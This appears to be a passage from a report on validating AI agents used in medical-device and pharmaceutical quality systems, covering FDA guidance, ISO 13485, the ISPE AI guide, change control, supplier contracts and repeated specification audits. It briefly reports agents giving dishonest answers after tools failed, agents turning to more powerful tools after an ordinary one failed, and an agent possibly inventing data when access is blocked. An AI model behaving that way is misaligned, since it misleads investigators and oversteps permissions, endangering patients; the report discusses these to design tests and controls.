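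Few firms could test every function this thoroughly, and three documents offer ways to decide where the effort should go.

The FDA finalised its non-binding software assurance guidance in September 2025 and reissued it on 3 February 2026 to match the new device regulation. The guidance covers software that device makers use in production or in the quality system. The firm assesses each software function separately. A function is "high process risk" if its failure could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. A firm may choose scripted tests for these functions, scaled to the possible harm to patients. Unscripted tests may be enough for other functions, and the supplier's own evidence may be enough for some low-risk ones.

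One example in the guidance is a system for managing nonconforming product. The function that opens a record and assigns an owner isn't high-risk, because the manufacturer has other ways to contain the product. The manufacturer therefore tests it without a script. Another function is used to decide whether the firm needs to correct or remove product that has left its control. If that function fails, a necessary recall might never start, so the manufacturer writes a detailed protocol and repeats the tests in different scenarios.

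The FDA's example of a data-analysis tool suggests that an agent's search for related deviations can be high-risk for a device maker, even though it only reads data. In that example, the functions that connect to databases are high-risk because incomplete data could hide a quality trend. The reporting functions are not high-risk, but only because the example assumes that nobody uses the reports for quality decisions. An investigator does use the agent's search results for such decisions.

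In the FDA guidance's example, software that might order the wrong material poses an intermediate risk if a qualified person checks the material before use, and a high risk otherwise. This makes sense when the person only has to compare a label with an order. But someone reviewing a fluent product assessment may miss many of its errors, so the firm should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before using their review as a reason to test less.

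ISO 13485 clause 4.1.6, as quoted in I3CGlobal's *Validation of Software*, requires a firm to document its procedures for validating quality-system software and to validate that software before first use and, as appropriate, "after changes to such software or its application". The work must be proportionate to the risk of using the software, including its effect on whether the product meets its specifications. RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices* lists CAPA and complaint handling among the uses covered. The clause leaves the choice of tests to the firm, and ISO's *Medical device software* (2017), a companion report, helps readers choose them.

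The words "or its application" cover new uses of an unchanged agent. If a firm starts using its deviations agent for complaints as well, for example, it needs to consider validating the agent again.

The third document is the 290-page *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*, which ISPE (2025) published in July 2025. GAMP is ISPE's long-established framework for validating computer systems. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, the guide adapts GAMP 5's principles to AI and offers a risk-based framework for evaluating, implementing and maintaining it. GMP Publishing's *ISPE* lists the system life cycle and the division of responsibilities between manufacturers and suppliers among the guide's main topics.

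| Document | Status | What determines the amount of testing | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Non-binding; devices only | Whether a function's failure could foreseeably compromise safety | Names AI tools, bots and automatic workflows, but not agents |
| ISO 13485, 4.1.6 | Binding on US device makers through Part 820 | The risk of using the software, including its effect on the product | Covers an agent as quality-system software, without naming it |
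| ISPE guide | Voluntary; regulated life sciences | Risk across the system's life cycle | Covers AI-enabled systems in general; the topics above are not specific to tool-using agents |

The FDA guidance also gives no example of software whose answers vary between runs, so firms have to develop their own sampling plans. According to Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, stakeholders had asked the agency to align the text more closely with similar guidance and to address concerns about validating certain kinds of software, but the agency did neither.

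A company that makes both devices and medicines could face two different sets of testing expectations. The FDA accepts some testing without a test plan and recommends system logs over screenshots. Under draft Annex 11, firms would test from approved plans and scripts and include screen images where relevant. The simplest way to satisfy both is to explore the system freely first, then turn useful findings into scripted tests that trace to a requirement.

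### Changing the model, a prompt or a permission

Validation describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Under draft Annex 22, a firm would evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify a decision not to retest. For an agent, three kinds of change are likely to come up often:

| Change | Scripted tests to repeat | Samples to repeat |
|---|---|---|
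| The supplier replaces the model | Output formats, tool calls and the response to refusals | All of them |
| The system owner edits the root-cause prompt | That the approved text is in use at that step only | Root cause, and any later step that uses its output |
| The quality unit lets the agent open CAPAs | All 84 combinations, plus tests for duplicate CAPAs | Every task in which the agent can call the new tool, including runs where other tools fail |

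Replacing the model affects more of the test evidence than other changes do. The gateway's code hasn't changed, so the old evidence that it blocks the release of a lot is still valid, but the firm can't assume that what it learned about the old model's judgement applies to the new one. Running both models on the same cases lets the firm concentrate on those where their answers differ. The firm should also add new cases, because the new model may make mistakes that the old test set wasn't designed to find.

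In Sethi and colleagues' experiment on failed tools, adding one sentence to the prompt almost eliminated dishonest answers. A badly chosen sentence could presumably do similar damage. The firm should therefore put even prompt edits that look minor under change control, and decide how much to retest based on the risk of the edited step rather than the number of words changed.

A new permission makes the agent's existing mistakes more serious. A poor CAPA plan that would once have stayed in a draft field could now lead an engineer to replace the wrong part. The permission also affects tasks unrelated to CAPAs if the agent can use the new tool during them. In the ToolPrivBench experiments, agents often turned to a more powerful tool after an ordinary one failed, so the retest needs runs in which tools fail.

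Under section 14.2 of draft Annex 11, a periodic review covers the combined effect of several changes. If the system owner edits the prompt four times in a year and each edit passes a small test, the firm should still run the full sample once on the resulting prompt.

The agent can also become unsuitable without any change to its software. After discovering the packaging-site error, the manufacturer in Pharmaceutical Online's account tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the classifier at a site missing from its training data.

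### What a buyer can demand from a supplier

Most manufacturers will buy the model, and often the whole agent, from somebody else. They remain responsible for it. Section 7 of draft Annex 11 and the FDA guidance suggest several terms for the contract:

- The supplier identifies each model version and doesn't replace it without notice.
- The buyer can test a new version before its release.
- The supplier describes each change and provides its own test results.
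- The buyer can audit the supplier, or see certificates and independent reports if an audit isn't feasible.
- The supplier reports quality and security problems within an agreed time and supports the buyer during inspections.
- The buyer can open and explain the validation documents at its own site.
- An exit plan leaves the buyer in control of its data.

The notice period for a model change has to be long enough for the firm to test the new model. If two experts each need 20 minutes to judge a case, 300 cases take 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Thirty days' notice would be tight, especially if the new model fails and the firm needs to keep the old one while it looks for an alternative. The firm should ask for a period in which both versions are available.

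A small manufacturer may not get such terms from a large model supplier. The FDA acknowledges that firms may have limited access to a supplier's information and recommends basing the level of control on the evidence they can get. The manufacturer could buy through a quality-software vendor that accepts the obligations, or run a model whose files it controls.

The supplier's test results are useful but can't replace the buyer's. A supplier can show that its model handles long documents well, but it won't know details specific to the buyer's site, such as that the cold store used to be called "Chamber 2".

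A firm can also check for unannounced changes by running the same 59 test cases every week. If a change raised the failure rate on such cases to 5%, a weekly run would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. A subtler change could go unnoticed for longer. The firm should also replace some of the cases from time to time.

### Repeated audits of a multi-agent specification

Before testing an agent, the firm can look for contradictions in the documents that define it, such as the prompts, process model, permission table and tool descriptions. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how long this took for AEGIS, a software-engineering system in which seven agents process a backlog of more than 2,100 tickets. The system's specification had eight files and about 7,152 lines.

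Calboreanu used Claude agents to check the files against a seven-part checklist, fixed the problems they found, and repeated the audit until a full pass found none. This took nine rounds over about five weeks in April and May 2026.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Finding only one defect in round 6 was a poor reason to stop, because rounds 7 and 8 found five more. Three of those five were in the category Calboreanu rated most severe, where one agent's output doesn't match what another expects. In round 8, for instance, one agent produced a field called "priority_score" while the next looked for "fix_priority". The second agent might have received nothing to sort by, without any error message.

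The most common defect was an outdated reference to the ticketing system, which appeared 12 times. Most of these references were left over from a change that removed one agent's ability to create tickets. The same could happen in the cold store if the quality unit withdrew the agent's access to supplier letters, because the prompt for another step might still include an instruction to read them. The gateway would block the request, and the agent might invent the missing information.

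The study can't show that nine rounds are necessary. Calboreanu changed the method along the way, loading one file at a time in the first two rounds and all eight only from round 6. Later rounds may have found new defects because they covered more files at once. He didn't test whether a single pass over all eight files would have found every defect. He also studied only one system, classified the defects himself, and stopped after one clean round.

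The auditing agents came from the same model family as the specification's author, so they might have shared its blind spots. Calboreanu tested this by giving models from four suppliers a 114-line specification, split across four files, with five planted defects. The OpenAI and Google models found all five in each of three runs. The Claude model missed a mismatch between agents in one run, and the xAI model missed an outdated reference in all three. Together the models found every defect, which is some evidence for using models from more than one supplier. However, this test was much easier than auditing the real specification.

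Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two consecutive clean rounds. The small test gives a rough idea of the benefit. If an auditor overlooks a particular defect one time in three, and the misses are independent, it will overlook that defect in two consecutive rounds about 11% of the time. More rounds would not catch a defect that the auditor can never see.

### A system that passes every test and is still unsafe

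A critic could argue that a system can satisfy every clause and still be unsafe. The cold-store agent could pass all these tests, with a signed record for each, and still miss the six-year-old record about the ventilation. The firm could still fit a new latch that wears out in the same way.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because some clauses concern results. Under section 2.8 of draft Annex 11, replacing a manual operation with a computerised system should not reduce product quality or increase the overall risk of the process. An agent that made investigations worse would not meet that clause, even if it had passed every test. But the critic is right about the evidence, because a firm's tests cover only the failures it anticipated. The firm can pass them all and still be wrong about whether it has met section 2.8.

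Quality managers can reasonably reply that validation was never supposed to catch everything. Under section 14 of the draft, firms would periodically review whether a system is still fit for its intended use, looking at incidents, changes, audit-trail reviews and supplier performance. Draft Annex 22 adds regular monitoring of a model's performance and of whether its inputs still resemble those it was tested on. The packaging-site error was discovered during such a review.

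That error was easy to find once somebody compared the sites, because it recurred in a pattern. The worn latch would be harder to find. The cold-store company checks whether its CAPA worked after three months, but the earlier door failures were six months apart and the latest came after eight. The company would probably close the record as a success before the new latch failed. It could extend the check to a year, or measure the wear on the latch instead of waiting for another alarm.

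Monitoring helps least with a single serious error. If the agent and both reviewers overlook lot B's warming during delivery, the lot may reach patients months before anyone looks at the case again, if anyone does. If 20 of 2,000 deviations a year contain such an error, a review of 100 random cases has about a 64% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error in a file that looks complete, which is more likely if she repeats the search from the original records without seeing the agent's version.

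The reply therefore works for errors that repeat, leave a visible pattern and do limited harm before somebody notices. An overlooked exposure can meet none of these conditions, so the firm has to catch it before release. For lot B, that means running the fixed query on the lot number every time and blocking the approver's signature until the query returns a result.
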